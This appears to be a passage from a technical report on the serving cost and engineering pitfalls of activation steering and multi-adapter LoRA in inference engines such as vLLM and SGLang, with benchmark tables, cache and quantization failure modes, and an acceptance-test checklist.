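The low running cost applies to adding a fixed vector, and many newer steering methods do much more than that. Measurements for fixed vectors agree with the arithmetic. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports about 61 milliseconds per token for Llama 3.3 70B without steering. The three steering methods tested were within about 1% of that, and one was slightly faster, so the differences were noise. *Dr. No* (2026), which uses a sparse autoencoder to decide when a model that reads images should decline to answer, took 1.0% longer than the unsteered model and used 0.5 GiB more memory, nearly all of it for the autoencoder. The Llama test ran one request at a time, when the time spent reading the weights hides almost any small addition, so the test doesn't measure how steering affects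 a full server.

Bao and colleagues steer only four tokens of the prompt, so decoding needs no steering. They correctly calculate that this takes 1/37 of the computation of steering every token. The saving is too small to affect a budget, because steering all 148 tokens in their example takes only about 600,000 additions, while the reference model does 16 billion operations for a single token. A better reason to consider their method is that it did less damage to the model's general abilities.

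Methods that run extra layers for each token are noticeably slower. FLAS, the network from the comparison by Yang and colleagues that moves the activations in small steps, runs a block about the size of one layer three times per token. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) measured a slowdown of 1.52 times on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 1.39 times on the 9-billion-parameter version. Better code might reduce these to 1.25–1.3 and 1.18–1.22 times. HyperSteer made prefill 3.2 to 3.5 times as long, because a second network has to produce the vector, but added no measurable time to decode. A server that reuses the same vector would run that network only once.

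Other methods check their output, which delays the answer. DIRECTER, from *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), does a calculation before producing the first token and can then run a decoding step more than once.

The largest cost comes from running the whole model twice. Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SteerVLM*, steer LLaVA 1.5 7B, a model that describes images, with a small trained module whose size is 0.14% of the model's. At each layer, the module compares the steered activations with what they would have been without steering, and finding those takes a second forward pass. Siyakumar and colleagues compared it with a prompt on the same model:

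| LLaVA 1.5 7B | With a prompt | With SteerVLM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU time | 137 ms | 372 ms | 2.7 |
| Processor time outside the GPU | 280 ms | 686 ms | 2.5 |
| Operations | 10.6 trillion | 20.4 trillion | 1.9 |

The number of operations nearly doubled, as expected with a second pass. The time rose by even more, probably because the code was not optimised. In one of the paper's tests, though, SteerVLM scored 0.78 out of 1 for expressing the intended attitude, compared with 0.57 for the prompt.

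Siyakumar and colleagues suggest running the two passes in parallel. This would shorten the wait for a single user, but a busy server would still have to do the work of both. On the reference model, software that ran the passes side by side could read the weights once per step for both. It would still do twice the arithmetic in prefill and keep a second cache for each request, because the unsteered keys and values differ from the steered ones. For the traffic in this section, that adds about 12 milliseconds per request, or $10 per million requests, which is twice what the cached 500-token prompt adds.

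## Running steering inside a production inference engine

In research code, steering takes about three lines of Python. PyTorch, the library most researchers use to write models, lets a program attach a function called a hook to any layer, and the hook adds αv to that layer's output. A production service usually runs the model in an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang. These engines get much of their speed by not running Python at every layer, so the same hook can slow the server severely or have no effect.

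### Why the hook stops working

A GPU runs small programs called kernels, which the CPU normally launches one at a time. During decode, many kernels finish so fast that the GPU has to wait for the next launch. Engines avoid this with CUDA graphs. At start-up they record the whole sequence of kernels for a range of batch sizes, then replay a recording at each step. In an illustration by SGLang's developers, the same computation takes 12 launches without a graph, 4 with a graph that breaks at operations that can't be recorded, and 1 with a full graph.

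Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) explain in *OrigaMI* that a replay repeats the recorded kernels with the same shapes and memory addresses, without involving the CPU. A hook added after the recording therefore never runs. If the hook was there during the recording, the graph includes its vector addition, but changing α in Python afterwards has no effect. To change α, the software has to keep the scaled vector at a fixed address in GPU memory and overwrite it there.

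Engines also fuse several operations into one kernel to avoid moving intermediate results through memory, which affects which values a hook can read. *VERS* (2026), which steers reasoning models in vLLM, notes that vLLM keeps a layer's newest output and the running sum of earlier outputs as two separate tensors. Adding a fixed vector to either one gives the right total, but a gate, or a method that removes a direction, needs the total. The sample vLLM code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) saves only the first tensor a layer returns, so it would miss most of the activations on a model that returns both.

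Batching can also make steering code miss requests. At every step, the engine puts the tokens of all current requests into one long table with a row per token, mixing prompts and half-written answers. Code that steers "the last token" then changes only the last row, which belongs to a single request. *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin by Alan Cooney that the UK government publishes, looks up where each request starts and ends in the table. An operator who wants to apply the same vector to every token can add it to every row.

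When a model is too large for one GPU, each GPU usually holds a slice of every weight matrix and computes part of each layer's output. The GPUs then add up the parts, and each keeps a copy of the total. The hook has to add the vector to every copy, or the GPUs will continue with different activations. If the hook adds the vector on each GPU before the parts are added up, the total will include the vector once per GPU, so a model on four GPUs will be steered at four times the intended strength.

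### What a Python hook costs

The simplest fix is to turn off CUDA graphs, which in vLLM means setting `enforce_eager=True`. Python then runs at every layer again, and so does the hook. Blum and colleagues measured the resulting losses on Llama 3.1 8B, split over two A100s under full load. The last column of the table applies these losses to the previous section's reference traffic, where a million requests cost $29 without any control.

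| Software | Loss of throughput | Extra cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| OrigaMI, inside the graph | Up to 6% | Up to $2 |
| EasySteer, with the graph split around the steering | Up to 39% | Up to $19 |
| EasySteer, no graphs | 56–82% | $37–$132 |
| NNsight and TransformerLens (research tools) | 85–99.8% | $164 or more |

A cached 500-token prompt adds $5 to the same bill. A steering vector is therefore cheaper than the prompt only if it reduces throughput by less than about 15%, and an engine with its graphs switched off loses far more than that.

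OrigaMI avoids the loss by inserting the steering code into the model before vLLM records its graphs. Throughput fell by an average of 1.84% across four models and nine methods, seven of which were steering methods. One of the models had 123 billion parameters and ran on eight GPUs. OrigaMI can also switch a method off in microseconds by disabling that method's kernels in the recorded graph. Without such a system, an operator who keeps the graphs has to restart the server to change methods. Restarting took 28 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B and 60 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter model.

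Controls that run a sparse autoencoder on every token slow generation more, even inside the graph. One autoencoder increased the time between tokens by 2.6–9.1%, and autoencoders on five layers increased it by 13.5–42.8%. They also use memory that would otherwise go to the KV cache. On Llama 3.1 70B, the server could handle 35 requests at once with five autoencoders and about 50 without them.

### EasySteer's own tests

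Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built EasySteer on vLLM, report much better figures for it. They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on one A6000, a 48 GB workstation GPU. While the model answered maths problems, EasySteer added steering vectors at every token. The vectors contained only zeros, so the steered model wrote the same number of tokens as the unsteered one. The table shows tokens per second.

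| Setting | One request, up to 128 tokens | One request, up to 2,048 tokens | Batch, up to 128 tokens | Batch, up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 67.8 | 67.8 | 10,248 | 7,563 |
| One layer | 60.6 | 58.6 | 9,194 | 7,244 |
| All 28 layers | 53.3 | 56.8 | 8,991 | 7,074 |
| Three vectors at all layers | 44.4 | 52.3 | 8,307 | 6,854 |

When requests were batched, steering all 28 layers with EasySteer reduced throughput by 12.3% on short outputs and 6.5% on long ones. For a single request with a short output, throughput fell by 21%. Steering one layer reduced throughput by 10.3% on batched short outputs, so the other 27 layers added only 2 percentage points. Most of the slowdown must come from work that EasySteer does once per step, such as working out which tokens to steer.

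These losses are much smaller than the 56–82% that Blum and colleagues measured, probably because the unsteered baseline was already slow. The A6000 can read the model's 3 GB of weights in about 4 milliseconds, but the unsteered engine took 14.8 milliseconds per token. The GPU was idle for most of that time, which suggests that the baseline also ran without CUDA graphs. EasySteer's sample code switches them off. If so, the 12.3% covers the slowdown from steering but leaves out the slowdown from switching off CUDA graphs.

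In batches with long outputs, EasySteer was also 10.8 times as fast as pyreft and 22.3 times as fast as repeng, two older steering tools. Those tools run on Hugging Face Transformers, a research library, in fixed-size batches. With a single short request, EasySteer was only 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast, so most of its advantage comes from vLLM's batching. The speedup is a good reason to move off research code, but it is little help in estimating how much time steering itself adds.

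Testing on a model this small can overstate the relative slowdown from steering. Without graphs, the CPU prepares the next kernels while the GPU runs the current ones, so a step takes about as long as the slower of the two. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the CPU was slower, so steering lengthened each step by the full 4 milliseconds it added to the CPU's work. If CPU time grows with the number of layers, the reference model would need 16.9 milliseconds of CPU time per step without steering and 21.4 with it. An A6000 takes 20.8 milliseconds to read that model's weights, so steering would lengthen the step by only 3%. An H100 reads them in 4.8 milliseconds, so the step time would still depend on the CPU, and steering would lengthen it much more. A team should therefore test with both the model and the GPU it will use.

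### Reading activations, and models on several GPUs

Teams that steer often want to record activations too, to build new vectors or to decide when to steer. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduces DMI-Lib for this purpose. DMI-Lib replaces the Python hook with a GPU operation that the engine can record in its graph. The operation copies activations into a reserved buffer on the GPU, and a separate CPU thread moves them out later while the model keeps running.

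Recording activations with DMI-Lib at seven points per layer added 0.4–6.8% to the running time of models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, tested in Hugging Face on an H100. Ordinary PyTorch hooks added 34.0–59.8%. In live serving with vLLM, DMI-Lib's average overhead was about 6%. The link between GPU and CPU limits how much can be recorded efficiently, and overhead exceeded 570% in a prefill-only test that recorded everything at 325 points. DMI-Lib leaves the activations unchanged, so these figures don't measure steering. Steering with a fixed vector needs no transfer to the CPU and should add less overhead.

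DMI-Lib's overhead stayed at 1.7–3.3% on models split over several GPUs. The evidence for steering such models is weaker. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) split models of up to 70 billion parameters over four A6000s, recorded activations at every layer and generated about 20 tokens per second with the largest. Steering Llama 3.1 70B at layer 35 shifted its answers steadily as the strength increased, so steering can work across GPUs.

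The paper also reports a 41-fold speedup and no loss of throughput from steering. But the speedup is over an older tool for reading activations, which reran the model for every layer, and the paper doesn't compare its engine with and without steering. The results also need caution because one table's caption still contains the instruction "Replace dummy values with measured results", and another table lists steering results for layers 35 and 62 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. OrigaMI's 1.84% is much better evidence of the overhead of steering across GPUs.

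### How a cached prompt can carry the wrong vector

Prefix caching assumes that identical tokens always produce identical keys and values, and steering breaks that assumption. Suppose the reference model has a 2,000-token system prompt, and the operator steers after layer 16.

1. Request A arrives with a vector for a formal tone. The engine processes the system prompt and adds the vector to every token after layer 16.
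2. Layers 1 to 16 produce the usual keys and values. Layers 17 to 32 compute theirs from steered activations, so half of the prompt's cache contains the effect of the vector.
3. The engine stores the cache under a hash of the prompt's tokens. The hash doesn't include the vector.
4. Request B arrives with the same system prompt and a vector for a playful tone. The hash matches, so the engine loads the cache from request A.
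5. The model writes B's answer while attending to a prompt that the engine steered towards formality.

The engine reports no error, and the answer to B depends on which request came first. The same thing happens if B uses no vector, or the same vector at another strength. *Don't Lose Focus* found that steering changes how queries match keys, and therefore which tokens the model attends to, so the effect can be substantial. A service avoids this problem if it steers every token of every request with the same vector at the same strength, and empties the cache whenever it changes either.

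One remedy is to give each combination of vector, layer and strength its own cache entries. According to a reply in the vLLM forum thread *Customize prefix caching*, the cache is designed around token IDs. But vLLM also accepts a `cache_salt` with each request, which is text that it mixes into the hash to keep customers' caches apart. An operator can put the vector's name and strength there. Every combination then needs its own copy of the prompt's cache, 262 MB in this example. This works well in a conversation that keeps the same vector throughout, but if the user changes the strength after 4,000 tokens, the engine has to reprocess the whole history, which takes about 160 milliseconds on an H100.

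Another remedy is to steer only the tokens that the model generates, so that all requests can share one unsteered copy of the system prompt. If the behaviour depends on how the answer starts, as refusal often does, the hook should also steer the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the first token of the answer from that position.

If the engine steers only the tokens it generates, a problem arises in the next turn of a conversation, when the first answer becomes part of the prompt. The engine reuses the answer's steered keys and values if they are still in the cache, but if it has deleted them, it recomputes them without steering. The same conversation can therefore continue differently depending on how busy the server was. The operator can prevent this by making the engine process every finished answer again without steering, but for a 300-token answer this takes 12 milliseconds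 and costs $10 per million turns. That is twice the cost of the cached 500-token prompt that steering was supposed to replace. Alternatively, the engine can record which tokens it steered and steer them again after a cache miss.

Turning off prefix caching also gives correct results, but the operator loses the $17 per million requests that caching saves on a 500-token prompt.

### Speculative decoding

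In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, then adds one of its own. Since it reads its weights once per pass, each accepted token saves most of a decode step.

If the engine steers the large model while it checks, the output is still correct for the steered model. But the draft model knows nothing of the vector and keeps guessing what the unsteered model would write. If each guess has a chance a of being accepted and the draft model makes k guesses, a pass yields on average

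(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)

tokens. With four guesses, that is 3.4 tokens at an acceptance rate of 80% and 2.3 tokens at 60%. A vector that lowered acceptance by this much would cost almost a third of the speed, even if the addition itself took no time. Some newer draft models, such as EAGLE-3, work from the large model's activations. These might follow the steering to some extent, or guess worse because their training contained no steered activations, so the operator has to measure the acceptance rate.

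A team can restore the acceptance rate by training the draft model further on steered answers, but a draft model trained for one vector may work poorly with another. The team can't add the large model's vector directly to the draft model, because the draft model's activations have a different meaning and usually a different width.

A hook that steers only generated tokens can also fail here without raising an error. If it treats a pass as decode only when each request has one token, it will treat the checking pass, which has several per request, as prefill and won't steer it. The engine then accepts unsteered tokens.

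### Quantization

Quantization stores a model's numbers in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, so they take up less memory and the GPU reads them faster. When only the weights are quantized, the activations between layers normally stay at 16 bits, and adding a steering vector works as before. But the activations differ slightly from the original model's, so the best steering strength may differ too. Since computing a vector from contrastive pairs costs less than a cent, a team should compute it on the quantized model it will serve, then check the strength again.

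Quantizing activations is riskier. Before each multiplication, the software divides the activations by a scale so that they fit the range of an 8-bit number. If the team fixed that scale using ordinary text, a strong steering vector can push values out of range, and the software clips them to the limit. If the software instead sets the scale for each token, one large value widens the rounding steps for that token's other values. With 8-bit integers, tripling the largest value triples the rounding error on the rest.

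An 8-bit KV cache has the same problem. SGLang advises operators to supply scaling factors for it and warns that the default of 1.0 may reduce accuracy. Factors measured without steering may not suit steered keys and values, so an operator who steers should measure them with the vector switched on, at the highest strength the service allows. If the service offers many vectors, keeping the cache at 16 bits is simpler but doubles its size.

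### What vLLM and SGLang support

vLLM has no built-in way to steer. As of November 2026, according to Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, it doesn't let users read or change a model's internal states. A proposed addition to vLLM (2026) extracts activations through the code for speculative decoding, but only to save them. SGLang does have a built-in option, `--forward-hooks`, which attaches Python functions to chosen parts of the model.

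| Software | Form | Steering it allows | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang's `--forward-hooks` | Built in | Whatever the operator's hook does | Same hook for every request; changes need a restart |
| vLLM Hook v1, from IBM | Plugin for vLLM | Vector and strength can vary by request, inside CUDA graphs | Ordinary PyTorch hooks work only without graphs |
| *vLLM-Lens* | Plugin for vLLM | Vectors can vary by request, on one or several GPUs | Relies on PyTorch hooks; other interventions need source changes |
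| EasySteer | Modified vLLM | Many methods | Only simple vectors run inside the full graph |
| OrigaMI | Prototype built into vLLM | Fixed and conditional steering inside the graph | New model designs need manual work |

SGLang's option has a dangerous default, because a mistyped layer name leaves the service working normally but without steering. According to SGLang's *Model Hooks*, if the name matches no layer, the server logs a warning and starts anyway.

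A plugin is usually easier to maintain than a modified engine, because the operator can install new versions of vLLM without merging code. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes a plugin that replaces even a model's attention code as the model loads, while vLLM itself is unmodified and still compiles the model and uses CUDA graphs. But plugins depend on the engine's internals, which change quickly. DMI-Lib's tests used vLLM 0.17, while this plugin ran on versions 0.24 and 0.27.

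Plugins are also improving quickly. When Yu and colleagues tested vLLM Hook at only one request per second, the first token took 10 to 15 times as long to arrive as in plain vLLM. The new version moves the steering into the graph, and Ko and colleagues say that this leaves little overhead in decode, though they give no figure. An operator who needs only one vector at one strength can avoid plugins by adding it to a bias term, if the engine's code for the model accepts one.

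### An acceptance test

Most of these faults produce fluent answers and no error messages, so a team should test the steered engine before it serves real traffic, and again after every upgrade. The test has to compare it with the unmodified engine at its normal settings, including CUDA graphs.

| Test | Result to expect | Likely fault otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts with a zero vector, always choosing the likeliest token | Same text as the unmodified engine | The hook changes shapes, precision or fused kernels |
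| The same prompts with the real vector | Token probabilities close to those from research code | The hook never runs, or acts at the wrong layer or strength |
| Steered and unsteered requests together | Unsteered answers don't change | The hook steers the wrong rows |
| Full load with fixed output lengths | Throughput within 5% of the unmodified engine | Graphs are off or split |
| One prompt with vector A, then with vector B | B's answer matches a run with an empty cache | The cache ignores the vector |
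| Second turn of a chat, with and without emptying the cache | Same answer | The engine steers earlier answers inconsistently |
| Cache hits over an hour of recorded traffic | Close to the rate before steering | Too many separate cache entries, or caching is off |

The zero-vector test isn't enough on its own, because a hook that never runs also passes it. Rounding can vary with batch size, so even an unmodified engine may give different text on two runs. The team should first run the unmodified engine twice and count the differences as a baseline, or remove this source of variation with SGLang's `--enable-deterministic-inference` option.

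The throughput test should use the zero vector too, or force a fixed output length, because a vector that shortens answers would otherwise distort the measured throughput. If the engine uses speculative decoding, the team has to repeat the test with the real vector, because a zero vector doesn't change the acceptance rate.

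## Serving many behaviours from one model

A company that sells a customisable assistant has to serve hundreds of customers from the same machines, and each customer wants the model to behave differently. Suppose 512 customers share the reference model, and each of the 64 requests in a typical batch comes from a different customer.

### Why merged weights fail

Merging is the cheapest way to serve one adapter but an expensive way to serve hundreds. Each merged model takes up 16 GB, so an 80 GB H100 can hold four with some room left for KV cache. Serving 512 merged models would take 128 GPUs, at about $3.4 million a year. Most of those GPUs would do little work, because each model can answer only its own customer's requests, and decoding one request at a time leaves most of a GPU's compute unused.

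The server could instead keep one copy of the weights and swap adapters, subtracting one product BA and adding the next. On the reference model, a swap takes about 10 milliseconds, and only one customer's requests can run until the next swap. Generating one token for each of 64 customers would take almost a second, compared with about 7 milliseconds for a mixed batch. In *S-LoRA*, Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) tested a version that switched adapters only when too many requests were waiting. It outperformed unmerged serving with one adapter, but its performance declined with more than two because the GPU was idle during the switches.

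Merging an adapter into a quantized base model can also erase the training. *EpiLoRA* (Tran and Yu, 2026) explains that rounding W + BA back to 8 or 4 bits changes a weight only if the adapter moves it by more than half a rounding step. A light fine-tune may move few weights that far.

### Batching different adapters

Serving engines therefore keep the adapters separate. For a request from customer i, each layer matrix computes

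Wx + Bᵢ(Aᵢx)

All requests use the same W, so the GPU can read it once and multiply the whole batch by it. The adapter products are much smaller, but they use different matrices for different requests. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that they can't be fused into the same batched multiplication.

*Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) introduces a GPU kernel that applies different adapters to different requests in the same batch. The kernel groups requests that use the same adapter and assigns each group to different parts of the GPU, so a single launch multiplies every request's input by its adapter's A matrix. A second launch does the same with B. Looping over the adapters is slower because it launches kernels for each one in turn. Copying all the needed matrices into one block first is also slower because it adds a lot of memory traffic.

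They tested four patterns of traffic, which later researchers reused:

- Identical: all requests use one adapter.
- Distinct: every request uses a different adapter.
- Uniform: several adapters are equally popular.
- Skewed: a few adapters get most of the requests.

On an A100, Punica generated about 1,044 tokens per second with Llama 2 7B under all four request patterns, compared with 1,140 for vLLM without any adapters. When requests used different adapters, the competing systems could batch only one to three at a time, and Punica was up to 12 times as fast. Nearly all of that advantage comes from sharing the base model's computation across requests.

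S-LoRA addressed the memory problem by storing all the adapters in the server's CPU memory, which is larger and cheaper than the GPU's, and copying to the GPU only those the current batch needs. While a batch runs, it fetches the adapters for waiting requests in advance. On the GPU, adapters and KV cache share one pool of small, equal-sized pages, so the space freed by a finished conversation can hold part of an adapter.

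Sheng and colleagues measured 8.05 requests per second with 5 rank-8 adapters on Llama 7B and 7.61 with 2,000. In most of their tests, throughput stopped falling at about 100 adapters, because each batch can use only a limited number of the stored adapters at once. vLLM now uses paging adapted from S-LoRA and kernels based on Punica's.

### Why separate adapters slow decode

Suppose b tokens use the same adapter matrix A, which has r × d entries. Multiplying them by A takes 2bdr operations. The GPU reads bd input numbers and dr matrix entries and writes br results, at two bytes each. Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *PreFT*, give the operations per byte as

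2bdr ÷ 2(bd + dr + br) = 1 ÷ (1/r + 1/b + 1/d)

This ratio of operations to bytes is always less than the smallest of r, b and d. At rank 16, it therefore stays below 16 operations per byte. An H100 can do 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so memory reads limit the adapter's speed. The ratio is about 13 when 64 requests share one adapter, and it falls to 0.94 when each decoding request has its own, because b is then 1.

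On the reference model, giving each of 64 requests in a batch its own rank-16 adapter adds 5.4 GB of memory reads to every decode step. This lengthens the step from 5.7 to 7.3 milliseconds and adds about $6 to the cost of a million requests. If all 64 requests share one adapter, the added cost is only $0.13.

Adapters slow real engines down more than this, because each adapter needs several small kernels that run one after another. Tran and Yu found that this sequence takes about 13 microseconds per layer matrix on an H100 with well-tuned vLLM kernels, although reading the adapter takes only about one. Quantizing the base model speeds up everything except these kernels, so the adapter accounts for a larger share of the latency. On part of a Blackwell GPU, the generation after the H100, one rank-64 adapter raised the latency of a single Qwen3-8B request by 16% with 16-bit weights, 26% with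 8-bit weights and 43% with 4-bit weights.

Tran and Yu's plugin for vLLM avoids much of the delay by having the GPU compute Ax while it reads the base weights, then add B(Ax) just before it writes the layer's output. For one request with one adapter on an H100, this cut the time per token for Qwen3-8B from 6.02 to 4.81 milliseconds. With 32 customers, throughput rose by only 5–9% on seven of the nine combinations of GPU and model, and by less on the other two, because the overlap works only for batches of up to 32 tokens.

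### Applying adapters only to the prompt

During prefill, the GPU can read a customer's adapter once for the whole prompt, but during decode it reads the adapter again for every token of the answer. PreFT, from Stanford and Tilde Research, avoids these repeated reads by applying the adapter only to the prompt's tokens. The adapter changes the keys and values cached for the prompt, and the answer's tokens attend to those, so the behaviour can persist even though the model generates the answer with its original weights.

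Lanpouthakoun and colleagues tried this with LoRA and with DiReFT, which edits the activations h after each layer:

h + Bᵀ(Ah + c)

A and B are trained matrices with r rows each, and c is a trained list of r numbers. If A were zero, this would add a fixed steering vector, but the trained A makes the change depend on the activations.

Their speed tests sent 1,000 requests to a modified vLLM, which processed up to 32 at a time. They compared ordinary rank-1 LoRA with prompt-only versions of rank-1 LoRA and rank-8 DiReFT, which have roughly the same number of parameters. They first ran the four traffic patterns from Punica with up to 32 adapters, all in GPU memory. Prompt-only DiReFT stayed close to the 3,606 tokens per second of Llama 3.1 8B without adapters. On uniform traffic, its throughput was 1.93 times that of ordinary LoRA. They then raised the number of adapters to 512, keeping 32 in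 GPU memory and the rest in CPU memory. The table gives throughput relative to ordinary LoRA.

| Model | Prompt-only LoRA | Prompt-only DiReFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 1.63 | 2.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.83 | 2.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, on four H100s | 1.87 | 1.90 |

These conditions suited PreFT very well. Half the prompts had fewer than about 17 tokens, while the answers averaged about 1,000, so nearly all the work was decoding. A service that reads long documents and writes short answers would gain much less.

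Memory reads also can't explain a gain this large. A rank-1 adapter for the reference model is 5 MB, so 32 of them add only 1% to the weights the GPU reads. Even if vLLM treated them as rank-8 adapters, the smallest size its settings allowed in these tests, they would add only 8%. Most of the slowdown in ordinary LoRA probably came from the small kernels that Tran and Yu measured, and better kernels would narrow the gap. With rank-16 adapters and perfect kernels, the reference model would handle about 22% more requests if it dropped the adapters after prefill.

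The quality results are mixed. The table compares the two ways of applying LoRA to Llama 3.1 8B. Loss measures how badly the model predicts held-out text, so lower is better. The other rows are scores out of 100.

| Test | Prompt tokens only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on instruction data, rank 1 | 0.633 | 0.624 |
| Loss on instruction data, rank 16 | 0.629 | 0.613 |
| Average of three ability tests after training on instructions, rank 16 | 49.1 | 51.3 |
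| School maths after reinforcement learning, rank 1 | 58.8 | 67.0 |
| Competition maths after reinforcement learning, rank 1 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| Writing code after reinforcement learning, rank 1 | 37.8 | 37.2 |

Lanpouthakoun and colleagues say that a higher rank can make up for the higher loss with almost no slowdown. This worked for DiReFT, but prompt-only LoRA still had a loss of 0.629 at rank 64, worse than ordinary LoRA at rank 1. It also did not match ordinary LoRA on the smaller Llama model or on a dataset of long reasoning.

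After training on instructions, the prompt-only version and ordinary LoRA did not differ significantly on the ability tests over 16 comparisons (p = 0.083). This is weak evidence that they are equally good, because the prompt-only version scored lower in seven of the eight comparisons on the 8-billion-parameter model. After reinforcement learning, it scored significantly lower, by 2.0 points on average. The true gap may be larger, because ordinary rank-8 LoRA's score in one school maths comparison is 53.5 in the main results but 73.3 in the appendix. With the higher score, the average gap would be about 2.6 points.

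The researchers expected the adapter's effect to fade in long answers, so they asked for texts of specified lengths, some over 4,000 words. Prompt-only LoRA followed the requested length as well as ordinary LoRA did. DiReFT unexpectedly wrote far too much. It reached the 32,768-token limit on most requests for 2,000 words or more, and raising its rank from 16 to 128 didn't help. Prompt-only LoRA is therefore the better choice for long answers, since a runaway answer takes many times more computing time than DiReFT's extra speed saves.

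In a conversation of several turns, each answer becomes part of the next prompt. The adapter should apply to it there, so the server has to process the answer again with the adapter. The speed tests ran with prefix caching off and don't measure this extra work.

### Memory for 512 behaviours

The table gives the memory needed for 512 controls on the reference model and for the 64 that one batch uses. If the controls apply to the answer's tokens, the GPU has to read those 64 at every decode step. The last column gives the cost of these reads, assuming the same traffic and rent as before.

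| A separate control for each customer | All 512 | The 64 in use | Added cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-16 LoRA adapter | 43 GB | 5.4 GB | $6 |
| Cached 500-token prompt | 34 GB (31 GiB) | 4.2 GB | $5 |
| Rank-8 DiReFT after every layer | 2.1 GB | 0.27 GB | $0.31 |
| Steering vector at one layer | 4 MiB | 0.5 MiB | Under $0.01 |

An H100 has 64 GB left after loading the model, so any one of these sets fits. The remaining memory can hold about 320 requests of 500 tokens at once with all 512 adapters loaded, about 460 with the prompts, and about 980 with the steering vectors.

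The adapter figure is for 16-bit numbers and adapters on all seven matrices of every layer. Adapters on the attention matrices alone would take up 14 GB, and rank-1 adapters on all the matrices would take up 2.7 GB. The prompt figure is for customers' prompts that differ from the first token onward. If the first 400 tokens are the same for every customer, the server can store the cache for those tokens once, and the total falls to 6.8 GB.

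The steering figure assumes that the server steers only the tokens it generates. If it also steers a shared 500-token system prompt, it needs a separate copy of the prompt's cache for each vector, which takes 34 GB (31 GiB) in all. Each adapter also needs its own copy, and 43 GB of adapters plus 34 GB of cache no longer fit on the GPU.

Moving inactive controls to CPU memory solves most of these space problems. The GPU then needs to hold only the 5.4 GB of adapters or 4.2 GB of prompts in use, and the number of customers can grow until CPU memory is full. Chen and colleagues give a loading time of about 2 milliseconds for a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model, although the advertised speed of the link they used implies closer to 3. Other requests keep running while the adapter loads. Even if every request needed a new adapter, the reference server would load only about 2 GB a second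 over a link that can carry about 32. The server can also keep the prompts' caches in CPU memory, since copying one back takes about 2 milliseconds and recomputing it takes 20.

But storing controls in CPU memory doesn't change the last column of the table, because the GPU still has to read every active control at each step. An operator who replaces each customer's cached 500-token prompt with a trained adapter will pay slightly more for serving. Shared-prefix attention doesn't help here either, because the 64 customers have no prompt in common.

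### A different vector for every request

Steering can treat the requests in a batch differently with a simple lookup:

1. At start-up, the server loads the 512 vectors into a table on the GPU, one per row, with a row of zeros for unsteered requests.
2. Before each step, it writes down the row number and steering strength for each token in the batch, always at the same place in GPU memory.
3. At the chosen layer, a kernel looks up each token's row, multiplies it by the strength and adds it to the token's activations.

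Customers in the same batch can use different steering strengths, such as 0.5 and 2. The memory addresses never change, so the engine can record the kernel in a CUDA graph. If customers need different layers, tables for all 32 layers take up 128 MiB in total, still less than two adapters.

Existing software for serving many behaviours from one model includes the plugin by Ko and colleagues and *vLLM-Lens*. OrigaMI stores one bit for each pair of request and steering method, and each method's kernels act only on requests whose bit for that method is set. Blum and colleagues checked that requests in one batch can use different methods.

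They also found that running six methods together on Llama 3.1 8B reduced throughput by 9.7% compared with plain vLLM. Each method adds its own kernels, so setting up 512 behaviours as 512 methods would be far too slow. The operator should build them as one method with a table. None of these projects reports throughput for a batch with dozens of different vectors. The loss should be close to the 1–2% for one vector, because the lookup adds so little work, but an operator has to measure it.

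Choosing the strengths takes more work than serving the vectors. Bao and colleagues note that trained steering vectors usually need a strength chosen for each vector. At the earlier price of $0.48 to grade eight strengths for one vector, grading 512 vectors costs about $250, and someone has to look at the ones that fail.

### When the size of a vector matters

For 512 customers, CPU memory makes adapters and prompts practical. The small size of steering vectors matters much more for a consumer product with a million users who each want a different tone. A million vectors take up 8 GB and fit on the GPU beside the model, while a million rank-16 adapters take up 84 TB. A million prompts take up only about 2 GB as text, but most users return too rarely for their prompt to still be in the cache, so the server has to process it again. This costs $22 per million requests, and steering would save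 nearly all of that money. Steering also suits a product with a formality slider, because the user can change the strength without a new prompt or adapter.

Business customers' instructions usually cover more than tone. They include refund rules, product names, banned topics and output formats, which a vector can't encode reliably. If 50 of a customer's 500 prompt tokens describe the tone, replacing them with a vector would save about $0.50 per million requests, and the other 450 would stay in the prompt. Even for tone, a customer who wants short, formal and cheerful answers needs three vectors, and adding vectors together tends to weaken each one. Steering also did much worse than one-line instructions on Bas and Novak's personas, and customers would notice that difference far more than the saving.

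Adapters can encode more complicated behaviour, and prompt-only adapters avoid most of the extra computation during decoding. Adapters suit customers whose instructions would otherwise run to thousands of tokens, provided that somebody trains and tests one for each customer.

### Signs of trouble on a shared server

**Slow first requests** usually affect customers who send little traffic. An adapter loads from CPU memory too quickly for the delay to be noticed, but if the server has moved it to storage that delivers 100 MB a second, loading takes 0.8 seconds. A request can also wait for a free adapter slot on the GPU, which may take about two seconds with 300-token answers. Neither problem is visible in the average response time, so the operator should plot the time to the first token against the time since that customer's previous request. Keeping every adapter in CPU memory prevents the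 slow loads. CaraServe, a system described in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), instead starts processing the prompt on the CPU while the adapter loads onto the GPU.

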